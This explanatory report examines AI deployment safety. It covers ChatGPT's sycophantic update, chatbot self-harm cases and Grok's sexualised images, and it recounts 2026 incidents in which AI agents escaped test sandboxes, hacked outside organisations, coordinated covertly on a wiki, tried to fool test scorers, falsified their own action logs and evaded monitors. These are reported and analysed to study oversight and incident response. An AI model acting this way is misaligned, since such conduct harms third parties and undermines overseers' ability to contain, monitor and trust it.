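An automatic stop needs a warning sign that a computer can measure before most of the harm is done. Someone must set a limit in advance and connect it to a control that cuts off the activity. Stopping must also be safer than continuing.

AI agents can meet these conditions when their operator controls the tools they use. The operator can limit how much money an agent spends, how many files it deletes or how many unfamiliar computers it contacts. The agent must not be able to change these limits, because it may do so while trying to finish a task. A combined limit should also apply to all agents. A thousand agents can overload a website even if each stays within its own limit, much as Knight's many small orders added up to a ruinous position.

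Stops are less suitable when the harm is hard to measure. A chatbot that gives slightly worse medical advice may show no unusual activity. Stopping an agent can be dangerous if it is controlling industrial equipment or is halfway through moving a hospital's records, so the operator needs a safe way to hand over or undo the work. Limits that are too strict interrupt ordinary work and tempt people to switch them off.

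### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Who controls the copies of a model largely determines whether its developer can use any of these methods after release. The trained parameters, or *weights*, of a *hosted model* stay on the provider's servers, so the provider can withdraw a faulty version, restore an older one or add a filter for everyone. If it keeps logs, it can also look for the people the fault affected. Customers who have built products around the old version may object to a sudden change, but they do not need to install anything for it to take effect.

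Withdrawing a hosted model does not undo what the model has done. If an agent has written insecure code for thousands of customers, that code stays in their programs, much as the faulty CrowdStrike file stayed on computers' disks. The provider may stop the agent within minutes, but customers could spend months finding and replacing the code.

*Downloaded weights* run on someone else's computer and need no connection to the developer. The developer can publish a corrected version, as Microsoft did before the Slammer worm, but cannot recall the old copies or force their owners to update. People who have adapted a model may have to repeat that work on the new version, and anyone who uses a model to cause harm has a reason to keep the version with weaker safeguards. The developer also cannot see how often people run these copies or stop them from running. It can widen access in stages only before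 it publishes the weights.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can replace the model for its own customers. Independent copies also have some safety advantages. Outside researchers can examine the weights to learn why a model fails, and a faulty central update cannot break every copy at once. An organisation with its own copy can wait while others try a new version. These advantages help with ordinary faults, but if a published model turns out to have a dangerous capability, the developer can only warn people and help them prepare for its misuse.

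## What have AI companies learned by releasing products in steps?

Iterative deployment, which means releasing AI systems in steps and correcting them as people use them, works well only if a company notices failures soon and acts on them. Companies that host their own models can act within hours, but they do not always do so.

### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI made an early case for releasing AI in steps in its 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*. The company defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is generally smarter than humans. It argued that planning for AGI without experience of real deployments was very difficult, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. Releasing weaker systems first would provide that experience and reduce the number of situations in which the company had only one chance to get things right. It would also give the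 public and governments time to adapt "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted.

Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* stated the assumption behind this argument. OpenAI now expected a series of gradually more useful systems, so it could learn from each one how to make the next one safe, though it conceded that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. If AGI instead arrived in one sudden jump, it said, the best preparation would be to treat every weaker system with exaggerated caution.

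Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research, thought the 2025 statement favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. He also accused the company of rewriting its history. OpenAI had used GPT-2, its 2019 language model, as an example of its old, cautious approach. But it had released GPT-2 in four increasingly large versions over about nine months and looked for misuse along the way, which was already a form of iterative deployment.

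Other companies have moved in steps for different reasons. Google kept its LaMDA chatbot inside the company until August 2022, when it began letting small groups of people try it in a few narrow demonstrations. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research. It waited until 2023 to release Claude, when the model was less far ahead of what the public could already use, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. Waiting meant giving up a year of experience with real users.

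OpenAI has since qualified its position. In *Our principles*, its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called iterative deployment one of the most important things the company had worked out, but added that it was not meant as OpenAI's only safety strategy. He expected periods in which developers and governments would have to solve serious problems before going further. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* that in October 2026 Altman told the public to accept that people will do some "bad things" with AI, but made an exception for catastrophic risks. That exception resembles the condition that trial and error works only if errors are survivable.

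Altman still defended releasing products in steps after OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. At a conference on 18 November he called those incidents lessons and argued that the only known way to make AI safe is to confront it with reality, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese account of his remarks. At the same event he said it would be "very bad" if companies treated the next four years like the last four, as TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports. Twelve days later OpenAI proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The earlier case had been mainly for trial and error, and this proposal would add a good deal of anticipation.

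All these arguments are about increasing capability in steps. A company can do this and still release each new model to everyone at once. OpenAI, for example, has released new ChatGPT models to hundreds of millions of people within days.

### The flattering ChatGPT update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. When someone mockingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. It also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

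Users complained at once, and by Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the update was a mistake. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains what it thinks went wrong. During training, a model receives scores for its answers and becomes more likely to give the kind that score well. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scores. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and the company believes the ratings weakened another part of the scoring that had limited sycophancy. Several changes in the update had each looked beneficial and may have caused the problem only when combined.

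The update had passed through several kinds of test:

| Test before release | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good | None tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Among the best of the candidates | They looked mostly for help given to malicious users |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users liked the new version | It measured approval and use |
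| Hands-on testing by staff | Some testers felt that something was off | OpenAI gave more weight to the user trial |

Accounts differ on how clear the staff's warning was. OpenAI's post-mortem says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But three employees told *The New York Times* that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal channel to discuss the problem (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*). Four employees told the newspaper that people in the user trial were also more likely to return to the new version every day.

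OpenAI released the model in stages, and the failure appeared in the first group of users. The company mistook it for success because those users enjoyed it. A larger or longer trial would not have helped much if OpenAI had still judged the results by how much people liked the model and how often they used it.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the numbers looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It could have had a sycophancy test sooner, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

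OpenAI reversed the sudden change in five days, but a milder form of the problem remained in the default model for more than four months. The company went back only to a version from late March, which Altman had included among the "too sycophant-y" ones, because going back further would have meant losing improvements in maths, science and coding. A less flattering default model, GPT-5, arrived in August. Some users missed GPT-4o so much that OpenAI soon let paying customers choose it again, and the company kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

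### Chatbots and self-harm

Some people at OpenAI worried about emotionally vulnerable users long before ChatGPT. In 2020 the company supplied the language model behind Replika, an app for creating a chatbot friend, and many users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users had been foreseen.

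Deaths brought the problem to public attention. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother sued the company that October, and it announced new protections for minors. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died in April 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT, which sometimes suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family.

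At that time OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. The company had all the conversations but could not see how common the problem was. Some of its first clues came in March 2025, from users who wrote to Altman about the extraordinary conversations they were having with ChatGPT. Journalists at the *Times* later found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to the chatbot. Nine had gone to hospital and three had died.

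Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could fail in long conversations and that its automated filter sometimes underestimated how serious a message was. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that on 2 September the company announced 120 days of work on protections for teenagers and people in crisis, including sending some distressed users' conversations to models that follow safety guidelines more consistently. Parental controls followed later that month. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the main improvement to the default model came on 3 October, almost six months after Raine's death. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in November, 21 months after Setzer's death.

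OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the company's first estimate of how many people might be affected. In a given week, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania was 0.07%, or 560,000 people, and the two groups may overlap. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that its figures could change significantly.

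The estimate cannot show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed or helped. About one in 20 American adults reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. To measure ChatGPT's effect, researchers would need to compare users with similar non-users, as with Vioxx and heart attacks, but OpenAI holds most of the records.

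There is better evidence on how the models answer. OpenAI tested the October update on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Its automated graders judged 91% of the answers acceptable, up from 77% for the previous version of GPT-5. Clinicians who rated answers to such conversations found 52% fewer undesirable answers than from GPT-4o, although two clinicians agreed on an answer only 71% to 77% of the time. If the model responded badly to even 1% of the 1.2 million people in the estimate, that would be 12,000 people a week.

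Independent tests have given mixed results. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit group Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems but could not pick up harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent both models the same 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs, and rated 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. OpenAI objected that the group had tested the model outside the ChatGPT app, where some protections do not apply, and before the October update.

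Long conversations remain a weak point. In a 2026 update, OpenAI called recognising a risk that becomes clear only over time "a difficult, long-term challenge". None of these tests measured whether the safeguards reduced the number of people harmed.

Users found the safer model, GPT-5, cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that it was not connecting with people and that competition had never been so intense. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That same month, Altman announced that ChatGPT could be friendlier again because OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems. An early OpenAI study with MIT, which followed 981 people for a month, had found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This may be because lonely people use chatbots more, but it is still a reason to be careful about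 making more daily use a goal.

### Grok's sexualised images

The failure of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, was immediately visible to everyone. At the end of December 2025, users of Musk's social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the results publicly, often under the woman's own picture. Some of the images showed children.

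The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January were sexualised, and that some 23,000 of these appeared to show children. It based these estimates on a random sample of 20,000 images. Its researchers could not see what users had asked for, so the total includes an unknown number of images that were not made from a real person's photograph. *The New York Times* made a more cautious estimate of 1.8 million, counting only sexualised images of women over nine days.

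On 9 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, but people could still use the separate Grok app and website for free. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok over the next two days, and on 12 January the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation. On 14 January X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes for any user, paying or not. Reuters journalists then tested Grok again, and it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts, even when they told it that the person pictured had not consented.

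xAI had the information it needed, so neither detection nor analysis explains this delay. Because Grok was a hosted product, xAI could have switched off image editing on the first day while it worked on a filter. The campaign group estimated that Grok produced roughly 270,000 more sexualised images each day without a restriction. xAI had also received a warning in August 2025, when a journalist at The Verge found that its new video tool made topless clips of Taylor Swift without being asked for nudity. The company acted only in part, and imposed its strictest limits after governments had intervened.

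### Driverless cars

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, has added passengers and places slowly. It opened its driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024 and in Los Angeles that November. In a new city it typically starts with trained staff behind the wheel, then lets employees ride with no one driving, and admits the public last. The number of people exposed to the cars therefore also grows in steps, which OpenAI's version of iterative deployment does not require.

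By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver. The company reports about 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated four for human drivers in the same cities. Its rate of serious-injury crashes is about 90% lower. Waymo's own researchers made these comparisons, and they had to estimate how many human crashes were not reported to the police. The record was also too short to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, since Kalra and Paddock calculated that this would take 275 million miles without a death.

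An average crash rate can hide a particular fault. In September 2025, somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo illegally driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. Federal regulators opened an investigation the following month. In Austin, the school district used cameras on its buses to document about 20 such violations during the autumn. Nobody was hurt, so none of them appeared in the crash statistics. Waymo changed its software by mid-November and formally recalled more than 3,000 cars in December, without having to take them to a garage. But the district recorded more violations after the software change, and in January 2026 the NTSB, the agency that investigates air crashes, began its own investigation.

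Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had expanded in San Francisco faster and with more trouble. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too and stopped. Its software had misjudged the kind of collision, so the car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

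California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide two days later and recalled all 950 of its cars. It estimated that without new software a similar crash, with a risk of serious injury, would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven only about five million miles without a driver, so even a complete record of those miles might easily have contained no such crash. A law firm hired by Cruise concluded that the company had not been open about the accident because of poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. Cruise's robotaxis never returned to public service, and General Motors stopped funding them in December 2024.

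Researchers can calculate how often driverless cars fail because crashes are obvious, companies know how far their cars have driven, and American regulators require them to report crashes. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, contrasts this with deepfakes, which have no agreed measure of exposure. Bystanders, police officers and school bus cameras recorded what the cars did, whereas usually only the user and OpenAI can see a conversation with ChatGPT. California could also take away Cruise's permit, but a company needs no such permit to release a chatbot.

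### Which harms did companies correct quickly?

OpenAI corrected the April update in days because its customers disliked it and restoring the old model was easy. Quick correction was much harder when the people affected liked the product, as many users of GPT-4o did, or were not the company's customers, like the women in Grok's pictures. Companies have been slowest to correct harm that builds up over months of private conversation, and nobody outside the companies can yet measure how much remains.

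OpenAI's other claim, that gradual release gives society time to adapt, has some support. In October 2025 California passed a law that requires companion chatbot companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. But the law came 20 months after Setzer's death, and by then OpenAI had replaced the model Raine had used.

The record also weakens the argument that companies must release products to discover how they fail. Krueger had found dangerous answers about suicide in 2020, OpenAI's testers had doubts about the April update before its release, and months before the flood of images, The Verge had shown what xAI's tools would do. In these cases, wide use mainly revealed how many people a known weakness would affect and created the public pressure that made companies address it.

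## How long did the AI agent incidents of 2026 go unnoticed, and did their lessons hold?

In 2026 several AI companies admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems or used them without permission, often months before anyone noticed. A *control incident* is an event in which an agent, without being told to, takes significant actions that breach its operator's limits. Most of the 2026 incidents happened during training or testing, not in products on sale, and the organisations affected had no part in the tests.

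In the table, detection lag is the time from an event, or the first event in a series, until someone able to act noticed it. A dash means a date is missing.

| Event | When it happened | First noticed | Those affected told | Made public | Detection lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI | At most 5 days |
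| OpenAI: agents' messages on a German wiki | About two months, into June | By June, by the wiki's moderators | – | September | Up to two months |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | By 10 September | 10 September | By October | Up to 84 days |
| Anthropic: three organisations breached | From April | 24 July, by Anthropic | From 27 July | 30 July | About three months |
| Anthropic: a fourth breach | January | August, by Anthropic | By September | September | About seven months |
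| Google: Gemini's breach of three companies | May | – | – | September | Up to about four months |
| Anthropic: false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September, by Anthropic | 7 October | October | 72 days |
| Anthropic: 20 US visa forms | August 2025 and May 2026 | Late September, by Anthropic | October | October | About 13 months |

Most of the dates for the break-ins come from the companies' own reports, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The Medicare and Gemini dates are less certain. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, says OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the Medicare breach and Google took roughly four months to confirm Gemini's. It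 also gives an unconfirmed count of more than 80 incidents, compared with the roughly 30 that four AI companies have disclosed.

Accounts differ on whether the August visa forms date from 2025 or 2026, but 2025 is better supported. PJ Media, a conservative commentary site, cites an official at the State Department, which received the forms, who counted 19 in August 2025 and one more in May 2026. If the August forms were instead from 2026, they went unnoticed for less than two months rather than about 13.

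A long lag does not always mean serious harm. The visa forms were incomplete, so the State Department never processed them, according to NDTV Profit. A spam filter stopped the false tip before homicide detectives saw it. But the police did not learn of the tip until 81 days after the model sent it, and nine of those days passed after Anthropic had found it. The earlier estimate of repeats uses this 81-day lag.

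### Testing and ordinary use

In tests of hacking ability, companies often switch off the safeguards that protect ordinary users, because they want to know the most a model can do. With the safeguards off, a test is safe only if the model cannot reach real systems, and the results are weak evidence of how often the same model would misbehave in a product. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model compromises the systems around it, and found that the usual ChatGPT setup could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the company's first three incidents.

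The companies made these measurements themselves. Judging by what they have published, they have also searched their tests more thoroughly than their customers' use. Anthropic's description of its largest search lists tests, training and internal logs, but not customers' conversations. Companies may know of few incidents in products partly because they have looked less there.

Revenue and user numbers are also poor measures of exposure because they exclude internal tests. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the experiments that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A model can therefore have a lot of exposure before any customer uses it.

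### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and data, noticed the intrusion within days. But an internal team at OpenAI had seen the underlying problem around 26 May. Agents in OpenAI's training runs had found an unauthorised way to leave messages for one another, and on 26 May some of them reached the internet from a system that was supposed to keep them offline.

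On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to agents taking a hacking test and decided the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents overloaded a shared system, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They removed the agents' access, closed the route they knew about and rebuilt the system. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents reached the internet again by a different route, and on 11 July they began breaking into Hugging Face.

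Poor communication and incomplete analysis were bigger problems than detection. The report of what colleagues had seen in May never reached the people who handled the July alarm. Their analysis also stopped at a direct cause, and they repaired a weakness in the software without asking why agents kept looking for weaknesses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

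The first repair failed much as the Comet's did, but the delay also created a problem that aircraft makers never faced. OpenAI was training models while the fault remained unfixed, and models can learn from a fault in a way that aircraft cannot. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents increasingly probed the limits of their surroundings during one training run, and that training sometimes rewarded them for it. That run contributed to the model that did most of the damage in July. The delay may therefore have made each later run more likely to go wrong, as well as leaving more time for repeats.

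The clean-up was incomplete too. On 19 July agents running a different model used material left by earlier agents to regain administrator access. Even a company that controls every copy of a model has to know where they all are to shut them down. After the investigation began, OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models responsible, but it found another version still running on 29 July.

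### How one disclosure led to others

On 19 July, an alarm about OpenAI's own systems finally exposed the agents. Investigators connected it with Hugging Face the next day, when they found stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them. They were able to compare their evidence with Hugging Face's public statement of 16 July. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

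Two days later Anthropic began to search the records of 141,006 old test runs for similar events, and it stopped all its hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found three incidents. The earliest was from April, so Anthropic had held the evidence for about three months before finding it. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, said the two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions either.

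Texas congressman Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He asked whether anyone had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July and who was responsible for checking the logs, and complained that the company had not answered.

The three incidents involved six runs, about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic reviewed. A random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have had nearly a two-in-three chance of including none of the six, so routine spot checks would probably have missed them. The rate may have been much higher among runs that were actually connected to the internet, because Anthropic counted every run that could have had a connection.

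Anthropic's first search was also incomplete, because the AI agents it used to choose which records to examine overlooked a group of tests with internet access. Staff found those tests in August while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The tests included the fourth breach, which dated from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other incident as serious.

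A later, wider search for milder cases turned up the police tip and the visa forms. It included tests in which Anthropic had deliberately given models internet access, where reaching a real website is normal and only what the model does there can reveal a problem. The model that contacted the police had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions did not forbid submitting forms.

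Aviation's reporting system grew out of a crash that might have been prevented if one airline's warning had reached another. OpenAI's disclosure did reach a competitor, and within three days it had led to the discovery of incidents in that company's tests, involving different models. Axios reported that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta also disclosed a real-world intrusion that occurred during testing.

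OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki about programming, to exchange advice on cheating in their tests, and made more than 15,000 edits. Moderators began deleting the pages in June. According to the Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site. The group took this as evidence that OpenAI had discovered the activity and intervened.

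OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in September (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known about it for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) asked when the company had learned that its agents might have coordinated on other sites too, and why it had not disclosed this.

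OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as another example of misbehaviour it had already described, not as a security incident. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI's view is that the industry has no standard for disclosing such cases. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) then found that agents had used more than ten other websites in a similar way, though this did not amount to hacking.

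An announcement in June could have warned other companies that agents were getting out of closed tests and coordinating in public. Messages on a quiet wiki might have alarmed them less than a break-in did. But Anthropic found its first three incidents so quickly that even a modest reason to search its records a month earlier could have helped.

### What the incidents had in common

Several of the incidents began when an agent could not complete its task by the intended means. In one of the earliest events at OpenAI, on 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files it could not open, and it tried to break into a shared system to get them. In the hacking test behind the July incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

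Anthropic's cases followed a similar pattern. Two of its models turned to real companies after failing to reach the fictional target in their exercise. Another was supposed to complete a practice version of a government form, but could not use it and submitted the form on the real website.

This common cause would be hard to see in any one case because each has a more obvious explanation, such as a software flaw at OpenAI or an open internet connection at Anthropic's testing partner. Haunschild and Sullivan's study of airlines suggested that organisations learn more from failures with varied causes because they have to look past the first explanation. AI companies have a similar opportunity with the agent incidents if they compare cases.

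The comparison also suggests that developers can guard against such incidents by removing impossible tasks or giving agents an acceptable way to report that they are stuck. Anthropic now trains models on tasks it has made impossible and rewards them only if they stop. It had early versions of this training before it released Mythos 5, the model in its most serious incident, but left them out of the final version.

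### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On 30 July Anthropic described its first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models. A harness is the software that runs a model during a test. Each model's instructions wrongly described its environment as a simulation without internet access, because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other. The models wrote in their reasoning that the systems they found belonged to the exercise. Anthropic was encouraged that its newest model stopped once it concluded its target was real.

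About six weeks later, Anthropic also attributed the incidents to two problems in the models themselves. *Biased reasoning* is interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and *recklessness* is a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were.

The new diagnosis rested largely on a method called resampling, in which researchers restart a model partway through a recorded run, change some of the evidence it sees and check whether it acts differently. Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. If it published the package because it mistook the internet for a simulation, clearer signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. Such signs made it mention possible harm more often but barely changed its actions.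 It stopped only when the researchers provided unambiguous proof that the internet was real.

In another experiment, the researchers showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real, so the model could interpret the evidence correctly when it had no unfinished task. The experiment does not establish what, if anything, the model "really" believed during the incident, and Anthropic's own researchers sometimes disagreed about this.

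Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Stating more clearly which systems were off limits might therefore have helped with Opus 4.7, but probably would have helped less with Mythos 5.

The experiments also cast doubt on the most reassuring result from July, that the newest model had stopped its attack. When researchers reran the model from points in its record, it continued the attack in most cases, so the original stop may have been luck. That single run had made the model look safer than it was, just as a few years without a crash can make an airline look safer than it is.

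Anthropic could not find one root cause in its training, but it concluded that leaving out exercises about respecting limits probably made matters worse. It had trained one version of Mythos 5 with the exercises and one without. Staff found the version without them more usable, and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. The version without them also did slightly worse on safety tests, but the difference seemed small enough to be chance. Anthropic released that version and now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. OpenAI had made a similar choice when it released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, giving more weight to users' approval than to testers' doubts.

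A follow-up experiment supports this conclusion. Anthropic used an AI model to grade other models' biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with more exercises of this kind averaged about 2.8. With so few simulations and an AI grader, the experiment cannot show how much difference the training would have made on the real internet.

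The July diagnosis was still partly right. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. But if Anthropic had stopped at that diagnosis, it would have repaired the tests without addressing the models' tendencies. Anthropic says it published its preliminary account quickly so that others would know about the incidents. Publishing early was useful even though the explanation was incomplete, because the affected organisations could start repairs without waiting for experiments on the models.

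### How much could outside investigators check?

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine the Hugging Face incident. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, and these seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it.

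OpenAI gives more weight to the explanation that the agents were looking for solutions online. The two explanations overlap, but they point to different precautions. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had an answer and were trying to make it look legitimate. The agents also wrongly assumed that the scorer checked how they had found the answer, so the attack gained them nothing in the test.

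Agents had also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, which bears on every search described so far. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records they checked. Investigators of AI incidents need evidence that agents can't alter, just as a pilot can't rewrite a flight recorder during the flight. Logs kept by the system that received the agent's requests are one example, but they may not last long enough. TechRadar's contributor says that companies typically keep them for 90 days. Ninety days after the Medicare breach, OpenAI had only just told Australia about it, and the first visa forms were more than a year old when Anthropic found them.

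The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and focused on events from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's terms excluded the earlier events in training, the later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's response. The records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say they disclosed any omission that was important to their conclusions.

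Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge considering how their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that groups like METR depend on the companies they investigate for access. He wanted dozens of independent people to have as much time and access as they needed. The American agency that investigates air crashes does not need an airline's goodwill to get access.

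METR has since called for deeper investigations. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. With that access, investigators could test OpenAI's account of how training contributed to the incident, which the August review could not do.

Anthropic's agreement with METR is broader than the terms OpenAI set. It covers records from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It initially lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic's revised diagnosis came from its own experiments, so outside review is especially important for its claims about what the models believed and why newer ones behave better.

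### Did the lessons hold?

After July, OpenAI removed the shared system its agents had exploited, isolated their virtual computers more strictly and restricted their internet access. It expanded automated monitoring of the agents' written reasoning and began work on a way to end tests automatically if staff do not respond to an alarm. It is also writing rules for when employees must report misbehaviour and who may stop a test. These rules address the failure to pass on the warning from May, a failure that better isolation would not have fixed.

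A new event on 20 September tested some of these changes. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a limit on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, and within days disclosed the event and paused other work with its most capable models.

Containment had failed again, two months after OpenAI had made it a priority, but the response was much better. After agents first reached the internet in May, similar activity continued for almost eight weeks before OpenAI connected it with an attack on another company. In September, OpenAI treated an apparently much less damaging breach as a reason to stop. One event cannot show whether staff would react as quickly to a subtler warning, especially now that the Hugging Face case has made everyone alert.

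OpenAI also says that its new monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weaker evidence than it sounds, because OpenAI used lessons from that incident to improve the monitoring. A fairer test would use a kind of misbehaviour that the designers had not seen.

One of Anthropic's existing monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the events as unreal. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half. Anthropic reports that newer monitors, which can stop a run in progress, reliably catch this behaviour. OpenAI's next model, Astra, revealed substantially less about potential misbehaviour in its written reasoning, so a method that worked on older models may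 work less well on it.

Newer Anthropic models have done better in simulations. In a reconstruction of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In coding tasks that gave models an incentive to leave their closed environment, the rate fell from 59% for Mythos 5 to 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1.

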